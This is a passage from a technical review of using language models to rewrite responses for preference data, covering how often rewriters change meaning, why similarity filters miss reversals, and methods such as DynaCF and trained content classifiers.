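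This evidence-guided method was compared with two simpler ones on 50 response pairs, using GPT-5-mini as the rewriter for all three. For random edits, the rewriter was not given the target behaviour. For direct rewriting, it was given the behaviour but no evidence phrases, and there was no filter. Two model judges scored the results from 1 to 10, giving high scores to small edits that made the intended change and preserved everything else.

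| Method | Judge | Adding a behaviour | Removing a behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random edits | GPT-5-mini | 3.17 | 1.82 |
| Random edits | GPT-4.1-mini | 3.33 | 4.21 |
| Direct rewriting | GPT-5-mini | 9.38 | 7.97 |
| Direct rewriting | GPT-4.1-mini | 9.44 | 8.43 |
| Evidence-guided | GPT-5-mini | 9.60 | 9.32 |
| Evidence-guided | GPT-4.1-mini | 9.49 | 9.19 |

Random edits predictably scored low because the rewriter did not know what to change, so direct rewriting is the more useful baseline. Compared with direct rewriting, evidence and filtering gained only 0.22 and 0.05 points when adding a behaviour, but 1.35 and 0.76 points when removing one. A likely reason is that the rewriter can add a behaviour in one place, such as a new opening sentence, but to remove one it has to find every place where the behaviour appears.

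The scores are weaker evidence about content. Each combines success at the intended change with preservation of the rest, so a 9 does not mean that the two texts make the same claims. GPT-5-mini also graded its own rewrites. The design can't separate the effect of the evidence phrases from that of the filter, which removes unsuitable cases. One published example is about why waves are "always on land". To make the response invite clarification, the rewriter replaced "Are there water waves on the moon?" with a question about which type of wave the user meant. The edit is small and makes the intended change, but it also changes the content of the question.

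### Freezing numbers, code and quotations

A developer can also forbid changes to particular words. One prompt in *PersRM-R1* (2025) tells the model to replace exactly five or six words with close synonyms and to keep the nouns, names, numbers, word order, tone and style unchanged, so the result is a near-copy that would be little use as a style pair. The model could also ignore these restrictions, since they are only instructions.

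It is safer to give the model no way to change the protected text. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) describes a privacy tool that gives a model a text with numbered gaps and accepts only a list of replacements for them. If a program then fills the gaps, the surrounding text cannot change. *CAMP* (2026), another privacy tool, replaces sensitive details with invented ones before the text reaches the model and restores the real ones afterwards. For a style rewrite, a developer could similarly replace numbers, quotations and blocks of code with placeholders, check that each placeholder appears exactly once in the output, and then restore the originals.

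Freezing a number does not protect the meaning of the sentence around it. If a placeholder replaces "1,200 mg" in the ibuprofen answer, the rewriter can still turn the limit into a dose, and the program will then restore the number in the altered sentence. The whole sentence needs protection, including "do not take more than" and the exception for a doctor's advice. Since the answer has only two sentences, the rewriter can then make only "Take ibuprofen with food" warmer.

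### How much to let the rewriter change

Small edits usually preserve content better. Zhu and colleagues examined 530 code repairs in which five frontier models had passed the tests but changed far more than necessary. A model classified 34.7% of these repairs as altering the function's outputs, its side effects or the data it modifies. Nearly minimal repairs almost never showed this or any other kind of over-editing the researchers looked for.

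However, pairs meant to teach invariance need a real difference in style, and changing two adjectives barely changes the style. A free rewrite can change the tone of every sentence, but it can also lose a condition or add a claim in any of them.

The number of changed words is only a rough guide to the risk that a rewrite changes the content. When Reber and colleagues asked GPT-4o to make a film review start with a vowel, it left most of the excerpt the same but changed "My girlfriend" to "An ex-girlfriend", which implies that the couple had split up. In an example from He and colleagues, the rewrite adds a clause claiming 80–90% confidence to the answer "You can expect around 70% accuracy", though that figure isn't in the prompt. Reformatting can change how a text looks without changing any words, as when a program turns paragraphs into a list.

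The best method therefore depends on the attribute. Changing lists and headings rarely requires a free rewrite, and deleting whole sentences is often enough to shorten a response, if someone checks what was deleted. Tone and jargon run through the whole text, so changing them usually requires freer rewriting and stricter content checks. Jiang and colleagues want edits that are close to the original but different from one another, so they make 15 edited versions of each response, each for a different attribute. A developer could do the same with styles, though the responses in each pair would still differ only slightly.

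The rewriter can also be trained to make smaller edits. *HyperEdit* (2025) proposes this for text, and Zhu and colleagues tested it on code with reinforcement learning. A working repair received a reward of 0.1 minus its excess edit, and a failed one received −0.2, so a working repair with an excess above 0.3 scored worse than a failure. On types of bug absent from training, the 4-billion-parameter model had an average excess of 0.050, compared with 0.189 for a version trained only to make the code work, and it fixed slightly more bugs. Using this method on prose would require an automatic content check in place of code tests, and the rewriter could learn to make changes that the check misses.

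## How often rewriters change substance

When a capable model paraphrases a chatbot's response, it seems to change the meaning about one time in forty. That estimate comes from one small experiment with a loose standard, and researchers who count individual facts in longer texts find far more changes. Much of the gap arises because studies measure different things:

- Distance between embeddings: an embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, and texts with similar content get similar lists. The distance between two lists shows how far a rewrite moved from its original, for whatever reason.
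- Judged loss of meaning: a person or a model judge reads both texts and decides whether the meaning survived. The result is a share of texts.
- Counted errors: a person or model splits both texts into facts and counts those that disappeared, appeared or changed. The result is usually a share of facts.

### Distance between embeddings

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) compares how models and people revise the same essays. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, university students wrote 86 essays arguing for or against self-driving cars. Each student then received an expert's comments and wrote a second draft. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the first drafts and the comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, with one of five instructions: revise the essay, make minimal edits, correct the grammar, complete the essay from its first paragraph,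 or expand it. They also ran the instructions without the comments.

The researchers embedded every draft and plotted the results on a two-dimensional map. The students' own revisions moved their essays a short way, in many different directions. The models' revisions moved them further and mostly in the same direction, into an area of the map that contained no human essay. The models also replaced more of the vocabulary. On a measure that is zero when two texts use the same words at the same rates, the students' revisions scored around 0.2 to 0.3, and Claude Haiku's general revisions averaged 0.476.

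The most striking result is for minimal edits, which should hardly move the text, but the instruction in the appendix doesn't ask for minimal edits. It reads "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count." With that wording and no expert comments, the essays moved by 0.347 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.240 for GPT-5 mini, compared with only 0.039 and 0.051 when the instruction was to revise for grammar. The narrower instruction restrained the models, which fits the finding by Zhu and colleagues that models edit code less when asked to preserve it.

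Adding expert comments roughly tripled the shift from grammar edits, from 0.012 to 0.033 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.013 to 0.042 for GPT-5 mini, measured with a different embedding model. The comments covered claims, evidence and reasoning as well as wording, so they conflicted with the request to fix the grammar. Some of the change in content may therefore come from the model following the expert's advice.

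Some of the published examples are clear errors. One student wrote that the advantages of self-driving cars do not outweigh the drawbacks, so America is perhaps not ready for them. Claude Haiku, revising for grammar, wrote that the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits, and that America is therefore not ready. It reversed the comparison, dropped "perhaps" and left an argument that contradicts itself. It also added that the country should wait until it can introduce the cars efficiently. Abdulhai and colleagues say that models frequently changed the students' conclusions, usually in favour of the cars, but they support this with examples rather than a count.

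Preference data differ from these essays in that a model usually wrote the original response. *ARB* (Perrone and Romano, 2026), a dataset for testing detectors of AI-written text, includes rewrites of both human and model texts. Four small open models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, each rewrote 1,800 human texts (news, stories and web pages). The same models also wrote new texts on the same topics and then rewrote their own work. The average semantic similarity between original and rewrite, where 1 means identical, was 0.886 for human texts and 0.949 for model texts. The rewrites of model texts also kept more of the original words. Models may therefore change a chatbot's response less than a student's essay, though the model texts in this dataset were already in the rewriting model's own style.

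These figures measure embedding similarity, so subtracting them from 1 to get 11.4% and 5.1% does not give error rates. A sound rewrite scores below 1 because changing the wording moves the embedding. A serious error can leave the score almost unchanged if it affects only one word, such as "not". The average also does not show how the scores are distributed. An average of 0.95 could mean that every rewrite scored 0.95, or that nine in ten scored 1.0 and the tenth scored 0.5.

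Perrone and Romano did not count errors of substance, but the lengths of the rewrites suggest that some may have lost content. The instruction asked for about the same length, with no important information removed, yet rewrites of human texts averaged 79.8% of the original length and rewrites of model texts 88.7%. Some of the missing words may have been padding. The software also stopped each output at 512 tokens, roughly 400 words, while some originals ran to 500 words, so some of the longest rewrites may have been cut off.

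Researchers often treat similarity between a text and its rewrite as evidence that the meaning survived. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) interprets a high similarity score this way. As a check, four of its authors rated 20 pairs of texts on a three-point scale. Even the top rating allows minor differences, which could include a change from "may" to "is".

### Judged loss of meaning

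*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) is the closest match to preference data. The researchers had GPT-4.1 paraphrase the chosen and rejected responses to 200 prompts from UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. They told it to keep all key information and nuance while overlapping as little as possible with the original wording. They read 40 of the paraphrases and judged 39 valid. GPT-5 mini then checked all 400 and marked 9 (2.25%) as potentially invalid.

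The two figures are close, but one failure in 40 is compatible with a true rate from under 0.1% to about 13%. The rate per pair can also be higher than the rate per response. If the nine flagged responses all belonged to different pairs, 4.5% of the pairs would contain a flagged one.

The one failure that the researchers found by hand occurred on a prompt with a single correct answer, such as the name of a country. "Peru" can't be reworded, so a model that must avoid the original words can only comply by giving a different answer. This kind of instruction is probably unsuitable for short factual answers.

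The measured failure rate also depends on the judge. In *Privacy Personalization Trade offs in LLMs* (2026), Claude paraphrased 250 profiles made up of people's tweets, and two model judges decided whether each paraphrase kept the contextual meaning. GPT-4.1 found 6 failures (2.4%) and Gemini 2.0 Flash found 20 (8.0%). The paper treats this as close agreement because both judges passed more than 90% of the paraphrases, but Gemini's failure rate is more than three times GPT-4.1's. Both judges also worked from a one-sentence description of each profile's core context, and most lost conditions or altered numbers would not affect such a description.

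Abdulhai and colleagues also studied stance. They asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness; 45 worked alone and 55 could use GPT-4o mini as much as they liked. GPT-4o then classified each essay as for, against or neutral. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among people who relied heavily on the model than among those who worked alone.

This is limited evidence about rewriting, because the heavy users had the model write much of their essay, so there was often no original text for it to distort. They also chose to rely on the model, and may have cared less about the question from the start. The questionnaire before the task covered attitudes to AI and writing but not money and happiness, so the study can't show whether a neutral essay misrepresented its author. A rewriter might well make a firm answer more neutral, but testing that would require comparing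 each response's stance before and after the rewrite.

### Counted errors

Liu, Soni and Nguyen (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs*, counted facts in both directions. Small open models rewrote hospital notes as "high-quality" text, and Gemini 2.5 split a sample of the notes and rewrites into more than 10,000 separate facts. It then tested two things:

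- Precision: the share of facts in the rewrite that the original note supports.
- Recall: the share of facts in the original note that the rewrite supports.

Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, and Mistral, with 7 billion, both left out many more facts than they added. In Llama's rewrites, 9.7% of the facts had no support in the original (a precision of 0.903), and 41.3% of the original facts were missing (a recall of 0.587). Mistral did better, with 2.8% unsupported and 18.8% missing. On notes longer than 2,000 words, Llama left out 69.1% of the facts.

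Splitting the long notes into passages of about 150 words reduced Llama's losses from 69.1% to 20.6%, but unsupported facts rose from 9.6% to 13.2%. A model that sees only one passage may guess at something explained in another. Mistral showed a smaller version of the same trade-off. Most chatbot responses are short enough to rewrite whole, but a developer who splits up a long one should expect the rewrite to omit less and add more unsupported facts.

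These rates are probably too high for ordinary preference data, because hospital notes are full of abbreviations and fragments, and the models were small and were prompted in a way that encouraged tidying up. The count also relied on one family of models to extract and compare the facts. On the coarser tasks of predicting deaths in hospital and readmissions, models trained on the rewrites did about as well as models trained on the original notes. When the task was to assign detailed diagnosis codes, their accuracy score was 4% to 10% lower. In preference data, a rewrite that keeps the gist of an answer can likewise lose the detail that made it better than the other answer.

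Rates per fact and rates per text are easy to confuse. If each claim has a probability q of changing, and changes are independent, the probability that a response with n claims contains at least one change is:

P(at least one change) = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

With q at 1%, about 18% of texts with 20 claims would contain at least one error. Llama's rewritten notes averaged 68 facts, so a 9.7% rate means six or seven unsupported facts in a typical note. Errors tend to cluster, so fewer texts are affected than the formula suggests, but each affected text has more errors.

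*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* has good evidence that most of the damage from model edits comes from a few large failures. In its tests, a model edits a document and then reverses the edit, for example by splitting an accounting ledger by type of expense and merging it again. A program compares elements such as entries and amounts in the original and the result, and scores how much of the original survived. After one round trip, Gemini 3.1 Pro had lost an average of 3.2% of the content and GPT 5.4 had lost 5.7%. In 6.5% of Gemini's runs and 13.9% of GPT 5.4's, a single round trip lowered the score by at least ten points out of 100. Over longer sequences, failures of this size accounted for about 80% of the total loss.

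GPT-4o, which Bharadwaj and colleagues and Reber and colleagues used as their rewriter, lost 54.4% after one round trip. This figure doesn't carry over directly to style rewrites, because the documents were long, other files were included as distractions, and most of the edits were harder than changing tone. Models also found large-scale restructuring harder than local changes to the text. The gap between GPT-4o and newer models suggests that a developer should be able to reduce errors considerably by choosing a better rewriter.

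Weaker models' errors were mainly deletions, while the strongest models mainly kept each element but got something in it wrong. A word count or a list of missing items would therefore catch many of the weaker models' errors but fewer of the stronger models' errors.

| Study | Task | Rewriter | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* | Paraphrase chatbot responses | GPT-4.1 | Responses that people judged invalid | 2.5% (1 of 40) |
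| Same | Same | GPT-4.1 | Responses that GPT-5 mini flagged | 2.25% (9 of 400) |
| *Privacy Personalization Trade offs in LLMs* | Paraphrase tweet profiles | Claude | Profiles that GPT-4.1 failed | 2.4% |
| Same | Same | Claude | Profiles that Gemini 2.0 Flash failed | 8.0% |
| Liu, Soni and Nguyen | Rewrite whole clinical notes | Mistral 7B | Unsupported facts / missing facts | 2.8% / 18.8% |
| Same | Same | Llama 3.1 8B | Unsupported facts / missing facts | 9.7% / 41.3% |
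| *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* | Edit a document, then reverse the edit | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Content lost | 3.2% |
| Same | Same | GPT 5.4 | Content lost | 5.7% |
| Same | Same | GPT-4o | Content lost | 54.4% |

None of these studies measures how often a rewriter that changes one style attribute of a chatbot response also changes its quality, which is the rate a developer most needs. The UltraFeedback paraphrase figure comes closest. Changing paragraphs to a list should usually be safer than that paraphrase, and lengthening or adding jargon is probably riskier, since length and jargon carry content.

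### Drift over repeated rewriting

Rewriting a rewrite can introduce new errors and rarely removes earlier ones. This happens, for example, when a pipeline shortens a response and then makes the short version friendlier. Reber and colleagues also add a second rewrite, which they use to even out typo corrections.

In one experiment in *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (Mohamed, Geng and colleagues, 2025), small open models rephrased 30 news articles over 100 rounds, with instructions to preserve the full meaning. Agreement with the original facts fell steadily through the last round, and it fell faster when several models took turns.

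Their main experiments repeatedly translated text into another language and back, which shows how errors build up. One article reported that a lorry driver was fined after a load of slabs fell off the vehicle and wrote off a passing car worth £50,000. After two rounds through Thai, the slabs had become one slab and the car was only damaged. After ten, a bus had been fined $50,000. By the fiftieth round, the fine had become compensation. Each version reads as fluent news, so a reader who saw only the latest one would have little reason to suspect an error.

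A more restrictive instruction slowed the decline, and so did a lower temperature, the setting that controls how random the word choice is. With the temperature close to zero, factual accuracy fell slightly in the first two rounds and then held steady. Developers often raise the temperature to get varied candidates, which may make the rewrites less accurate.

A model's score after a few edits is a poor guide to its score after many. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 scored 91.5 and 91.1 out of 100 after two edits, but 48.3 and 64.1 after 20. Scores are also lower for longer documents. After 20 edits, GPT 5.4 scored 91.4 on documents of about 1,000 tokens, but 59.9 on documents ten times as long.

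Some drift is hard to notice because only details are lost. When Liu, Soni and Nguyen had models rewrite clinical notes five times in a row, predictions of readmission stayed stable while the accuracy of diagnosis codes kept falling.

### Kinds of substantive change

The table gives an invented example of each kind of change, with the circumstances in which it is most likely.

| Change | Original | Rewrite | When to expect it |
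|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | Boil the egg for ten minutes, then cool it in cold water | Boil the egg for ten minutes | Shortening, simplifying, making vaguer |
| Addition | The museum opens at ten | The museum opens at ten and is free on Sundays | Lengthening, adding jargon |
| Altered number or name | Take the 8:15 train | Take the 8:50 train | Mostly random |
| Lost negation or condition | Delete the folder if the backup has finished | Delete the folder | Conditions when shortening; negations mostly random |
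| Changed certainty | The rash may be an allergy | The rash is an allergy | Confident, concise or plain style |
| Changed compliance | I can't suggest a dose without knowing your weight | A typical dose is 400 mg | Warmer or more agreeable tone |
| Silent repair | The Battle of Hastings was in 1067 | The Battle of Hastings was in 1066 | Any rewrite of a response with an error |

Content changes caused by changing the target attribute are consistent across pairs. For example, if every shortened response loses a caveat, missing caveats will be correlated with shorter length throughout the data. Random errors, such as a mistyped train time, make individual labels wrong but have no consistent link to the style.

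The division isn't perfect. Omissions are common and occur even when nobody has asked for a shorter text, as the clinical notes and the shrinking rewrites in ARB suggest. Additions become more likely when the source contains little usable information. *Where Does the Signal Live?* (2026) describes an audit of 501 medical texts that a model had rephrased as training data for other models. The rewriter sometimes invented a fluent clinical story when a source was thin or noisy. A developer who asks for a three-paragraph version of a one-line answer creates similar conditions.

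The same audit found that rewriters turned hedged statements into confident ones and, in one case, reversed a prescribing guideline. A model judge checked for invented facts, altered negations and changed clinical relations. The researchers read every pair it had flagged for invention and found that most of the flags were correct. Some of the incorrect flags were for harmless explanations of terms already in the source.

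Random errors often involve a single word or number. Liu, Soni and Nguyen found that models mistook blood pressure values for breathing rates and filled in names and dates that the hospital had blanked out. The most common error they found was misreading the clinical context. In *Say It Another Way* (2025), a GPT model asked to change only the prepositions in a sentence turned "family with young kids" into "family alongside young kids", which no longer makes clear that the children belong to the family. Human annotators agreed that this was an error.

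Changes in compliance are the least studied of these changes. Perrone and Romano found that 0.08% of their generated texts looked like refusals or policy disclaimers, but in these cases the model declined the writing task itself. The figure doesn't measure how often a rewriter turns a refusal into help, or help into a refusal. Most studies of rewriting can't measure this because they use texts such as news articles, essays and clinical notes, which contain no requests to comply with.

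### Silent repair

A rewriter may correct a mistake without flagging the change. *AtomEval* (Cen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model was supposed to reword a false claim about a film's release year but substituted the correct year, which was in the material it had been given. A rewriter in a preference pipeline usually has no such material, but it will have learned many of the relevant facts in training.

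Correcting errors during a rewrite does the most harm to rejected responses, because those errors are often why they were rejected. Suppose annotators rejected an answer only because it dated the Battle of Hastings to 1067, and a rewriter told to make the answer wordier also corrects the date. Wordiness is then the only visible reason for the rejection, so a reward model trained on such pairs would learn to penalise it.

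Repairing a chosen response causes less trouble than repairing a rejected one, because any win the repaired version inherits is still correct. Labeling the original and the repaired version as a tie is wrong whether the original was chosen or rejected.

Rewriters probably also repair rejected responses more often than chosen ones, since rejected responses contain more mistakes. Suppose that half of rejected responses and a tenth of chosen ones contain one factual error, and that a rewriter corrects a fifth of these errors. It would repair 10% of the rejected responses and 2% of the chosen ones. A developer who measured the rate on an equal mixture of the two would find 6%, which underestimates the rate among rejected responses, where the problem matters most.

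A preference label can still be correct after a rewriter fixes an error in the rejected answer. An answer that was rude, incomplete and wrong about a date may still be the worse one after the date is corrected. The label is most likely to become wrong when a single fact decided the comparison, as in arithmetic, code and short factual questions. In these cases, the fix may change only one character.

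*Resource for Error Analysis in Text Simplification* (2025) separates faithfulness errors, in which the new text contradicts its source, from factuality errors, in which it is wrong about the world. A rewriter that corrects a mistake in the original without saying so produces text that is unfaithful but factually correct. Ordinary accuracy checks therefore miss the change, and only a comparison with the original can reveal it.

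We can learn almost nothing from the existing rates about how often rewriters repair errors in the original. Mohamed and colleagues assume that their original articles are correct, so any correction would count as a loss of accuracy. A fact count like the one for clinical notes would record a correction as one missing fact and one unsupported fact, which would make it indistinguishable from an ordinary error.

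A developer could measure the rate fairly simply by planting known errors in good responses, asking for the usual style changes, and counting how many errors disappear. Zhu and colleagues similarly planted bugs in code, though they wanted the model to fix them. The developer would need to repeat the test for each new rewriter, because a more capable model probably makes fewer random slips but recognises more of the mistakes it is supposed to leave alone.

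## Similarity scores, trained filters and fixed rules

Some checks take very little compute because they don't need a large language model to read the rewrite. A program can count shared words, compare numbers or measure the distance between the embeddings of the original and the rewrite. These checks catch gross failures, such as an empty output or a reply to the text instead of a rewrite. They are much worse at catching a missing "not" or a lost condition, because these errors change very few words.

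### Word overlap and fixed rules

Token overlap is the share of one text's words that also occur in the other. If O is the set of different words in the original and R is the set in the rewrite, there are two ways to measure it:

share of the original kept = |O ∩ R| / |O|

share of the rewrite found in the original = |O ∩ R| / |R|

The first measure falls when the rewriter drops words, and the second falls when it adds them. The ibuprofen answer has 17 different words, counting "1,200" as a word. The friendly rewrite that turns the limit into a dose has 11, and the two texts share seven. The first measure is 7/17, or 0.41, and the second is 7/11, or 0.64. With a threshold of 0.55, a developer would reject this rewrite on the first measure and accept it on the second.

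Two more invented rewrites show a bigger problem. One deletes only "Do not" from the original. The other keeps the original's meaning: "Have your ibuprofen at mealtimes, and stay within 1,200 mg daily unless your doctor advises otherwise."

| Rewrite | Same answer? | Share of original kept | Share of rewrite found in original | Keeps "1,200"? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Do not" deleted | No | 0.88 | 1.00 | Yes |
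| Limit becomes a dose | No | 0.41 | 0.64 | Yes |
| Sound rewrite | Yes | 0.29 | 0.33 | Yes |

The rewrite that tells people to exceed the limit scores highest, and the only sound one scores lowest. Frias (2026) argues in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* that this pattern is general, because reversing an instruction takes a word or two while rephrasing it replaces most of the words. Frias measured overlap as the number of words two texts share divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined. Naturally worded reversals scored about 0.72 against their originals, and faithful full rewrites scored about 0.06.

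With fixed rules, a program can extract the numbers, names, quotations and code from both texts and reject the rewrite if any are missing or new. This reliably catches an 8:15 train that becomes an 8:50 train. But all three ibuprofen rewrites pass, because the rule checks only that "1,200" appears, not whether it is a limit or a dose. Comparing names has the same weakness, since "Anna owes Ben" and "Ben owes Anna" contain the same names. The rules can also reject accurate rewrites, such as one that changes "1,200 mg" to "1.2 g". Code is easier to check if only the explanation around it should change, because the program can require an exact copy.

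A developer could also count words such as "not", "unless", "only" and "may" in the original and the rewrite. Both faulty ibuprofen rewrites lose "not", so this check would flag them. It would also flag the sound rewrite, because "stay within" expresses a limit without a "not". The check is probably better for choosing which rewrites to review than for rejecting them.

### Cosine similarity

Embeddings are supposed to solve the problem of synonyms. The usual way to compare two of them is the cosine of the angle between them:

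cos(a, b) = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σ aᵢ² × √Σ bᵢ²)

Here a and b are the two lists of numbers. The cosine is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The developer accepts the rewrite if the cosine is above a chosen threshold.

The simplest list has a 1 for every word in the text and a 0 for every other word. With these lists, the cosine with the original ibuprofen answer is 0.94 for the reversal, which drops "Do not", 0.51 when the limit becomes a dose and 0.31 for the sound rewrite. An embedding model learns its numbers from examples of related texts, so it should place "food" and "mealtimes" close together and give the sound rewrite a much higher score. To be useful as a content check, it must also score the sound rewrite above the reversal.

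Embedding models often fail to place a paraphrase closer to the original sentence than a negation. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, compared the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with its negation and with a near-paraphrase that people had rated 0.96 out of 1 for similarity. Eight of nine embedding models placed the negation closer to the original, and the ninth gave a tie. The models did better on a larger set of sentences, placing the paraphrase closer 77% of the time when people had rated it between 0.8 and 1. When people had rated it between 0.6 and 0.8, the negation was closer slightly more than half the time.

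In a long text, one wrong word has even less effect on the score. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives the example of a 44-word sentence about grant funding that "may be available". Changing this to "may very well be available" gives a cosine of 0.96 with the original, and negating the sentence gives 0.98. Chatbot responses are often several times longer. Some models also cut off the end of a long text. The widely used all-mpnet-base-v2 uses only the first 384 word pieces by default, as one of its maintainers confirms in *max model size / max seq length*, a discussion opened by paulmoonraker. If two answers differ only after that point, their cosine is 1.

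Embedding models also handle numbers poorly. Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, tested 13 models on questions such as who owns over 15% of a company, with one answer mentioning a 20% stake and the other a 5% stake. The models placed the correct answer closer to the question 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That task differs somewhat from comparing a rewrite with its original, but Opitz and Michail (2026), in *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways*, found a similar weakness when comparing quantities directly. The two models they examined most closely put 2.5 metres closer to 7.5 metres than to 3 metres, apparently because the digits look more alike. None of their 24 models tracked physical distance well, and larger models were not clearly better.

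Changes in hedging may be at least as hard to detect as changes in negation. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) describes hedging as even less studied than negation in embedding research, so developers have little evidence that a cosine check would detect a change from "may" to "is".

Frias ran the most direct test of a cosine threshold as a content check, in an audit of a "drift guard" in a working system. The guard was meant to flag rewrites that no longer gave the same instruction, and it accepted any rewrite with a cosine of at least 0.60. It accepted all 56 rewrites with a changed meaning. One of them changed an instruction to withhold a study drug from participants with chest tightness into an instruction to administer it, and its cosine was 0.96. All 56 would also have cleared the 0.7 threshold that Wu and colleagues use in *reWordBench*, though their embedding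 model may give different scores.

A higher threshold would not have helped much. The faulty rewrites scored between 0.832 and 0.9997, and the scores of 15 faithful ones fell entirely within that range, between 0.869 and 0.993. Even when Frias chose the threshold using the test data, balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates on faulty and faithful rewrites) was at most 0.58, compared with 0.50 for guessing. The guard did worst when "must" became "should" or a quantity changed, usually scoring the faulty rewrite higher than a faithful one. For negations and deleted conditions, it did this only slightly more than half the time.

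Frias then tried combining cosine similarity with word overlap. Balanced accuracy was 0.75 on one set of rewrites but only 0.53 on another set, written separately. A developer who tested only on the first set would have had good reason to adopt the combined check. Better embedding models may be more promising. When reversals and paraphrases had the same word overlap, the best two models scored the paraphrase higher than the reversal 79% to 90% of the time. These are small tests on short instructions, labeled by a single annotator, so the exact figures could easily change. The failures fit what Cao and others found with different texts and models.

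A low cosine similarity is still a useful warning that something has gone badly wrong, and a very high one can reveal a near-copy that adds nothing to training, but neither is a good reason to accept a rewrite.

### DynaCF

Fixed rules are easier to defend if a bad edit can do only limited harm. DynaCF (Liu and colleagues, June 2026) takes this approach, using the edited responses only to set the weights of the original pairs.

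For chat and safety prompts, the rules remove formatting, filler and repeated sentences, and replace confident or flattering phrases with neutral ones. If the chosen response is much longer than the rejected one, they also shorten it. For mathematics, they remove greetings and headings but leave equations alone. For code, they mostly trim the explanation around the program.

An edited response must differ from the original and have a token overlap with it of at least 0.55 for chat and safety, 0.75 for code and 0.85 for mathematics. Edits to mathematics and code must also keep every number. The ibuprofen answer would presumably count as chat, so the rule about numbers wouldn't apply, and the version without "Do not" would pass even the threshold for mathematics. Liu and colleagues don't specify the direction in which they measure overlap. This matters because most of their edits delete text,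 and a text made only by deletion has an overlap of 1 on the second measure however much is missing.

Some of the rules are designed to change an answer's content. One removes "unsupported" claims about a program's efficiency, although a fixed rule can't easily check whether a claim is supported. Replacing confident phrases with neutral ones can also change how certain an answer is.

During training, the reward model scores the original pair and then scores it again with each edited version of the chosen response. If m is the original gap between the chosen and rejected scores, and m′ is the gap after an edit, the sensitivity and weight of the pair are:

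s = average of |m − m′| + μ × (share of edits for which m′ < 0)

weight = max(0.1, 1 − s)

The constant μ sets an extra penalty for edits that reverse the preference. If the only edit reduces the gap from 1.5 to 1.2, s is 0.3 and the pair gets a weight of 0.7. If the edit instead accidentally deletes the ibuprofen limit and the gap falls to 0.2, the weight is 0.1. Training loses most of the benefit of a good pair, but the pair's label is still correct. If the developer had labelled the original and the faulty edit a tie, training would have taught the reward model that the limit doesn't matter. When no edit passes the checks, the pair keeps its full weight.

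Liu and colleagues compared this with standard training on RM-Bench:

| Reward model | Training | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Standard | 91.3% | 74.4% | 41.3% | 69.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | DynaCF | 91.1% | 78.2% | 50.0% | 73.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | Standard | 90.3% | 76.6% | 49.8% | 72.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | DynaCF | 90.4% | 78.0% | 54.4% | 74.2% |

The gains are largest on the Hard part, where style favours the worse response, and accuracy on the Easy part hardly changes. We would expect this pattern if the models relied less on style. The smaller model still does no better than guessing on the Hard part, which leaves much of the problem unsolved.

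Rules that regularly delete what makes good answers good can still do some harm, because they reduce the weight of the pairs that teach the model most about substance. Liu and colleagues found that badly chosen weights can be worse than none. When they calculated the weights once, before training, overall accuracy on RM-Bench was 66.4%, compared with 69.0% from standard training. They think this happened because an untrained model's scores are a poor guide to which pairs will later encourage shortcuts. Their full method uses standard weights for an initial period, then recalculates the weights throughout the rest of training.

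They also trained directly on the edited responses, counting each one as the winner because its original had won. The average score over three benchmarks fell from 74.9 to 74.4 when these pairs had a small influence on the loss, and to 73.8 when they had a larger one. The differences are small and there is only one score for each setting, but a decline is what one would expect if some edits were faulty. The researchers caution that their edits may occasionally alter useful information or leave some of the unwanted style in place, but they don't report how often this happens.

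### A filter trained on its own pairs

Kim and colleagues use a trained classifier instead of a fixed threshold. They started with 699,000 preference pairs and kept 225,358 in which the preferred response was longer and the two responses fell into different length bands, leaving out pairs at opposite extremes. From these they sampled 50,000 pairs. GPT-4o-mini then wrote two kinds of rewrite:

- Content-fixed rewrites change the length and are supposed to keep the meaning. The model adds or removes filler, repeats or cuts points, paraphrases, or changes the format.
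- Length-fixed rewrites keep roughly the same length and are supposed to change the meaning. The model removes details, substitutes facts or adds new examples.

The classifier is a fine-tuned version of all-mpnet-base-v2. It takes both texts together as input and estimates the probability that they have the same content. A content-fixed rewrite passes if the probability is at least 0.5, and a length-fixed rewrite passes if it is below 0.5.

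| Kind of rewrite | Before the filter | After the filter | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content-fixed | 474,000 | 473,000 | About 0.2% |
| Length-fixed | 471,000 | 466,000 | About 1.1% |

The paper's text gives 472,000 for the first group after filtering, which would make the rejection rate about 0.4%.

It would be surprising if such a low rate meant that GPT-4o-mini almost never changed the content by mistake. When GPT-4.1 paraphrased chatbot responses without having to change their length, GPT-5 mini flagged 2.25% as potentially invalid. GPT-4o-mini had a harder task, since it typically had to make the text 40% shorter or longer.

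The classifier's training is a more likely explanation. Kim and colleagues trained it on the same rewrites that it later filtered. They labelled every content-fixed pair "same content" and every length-fixed pair "different content", so the labels came from the instruction given to GPT-4o-mini, not from reading the rewrites. If the friendly ibuprofen rewrite had been in the content-fixed group, the classifier would have been taught that it preserved the content. The classifier may therefore have rejected very few pairs simply because it had learned to recognise which instruction produced each one.

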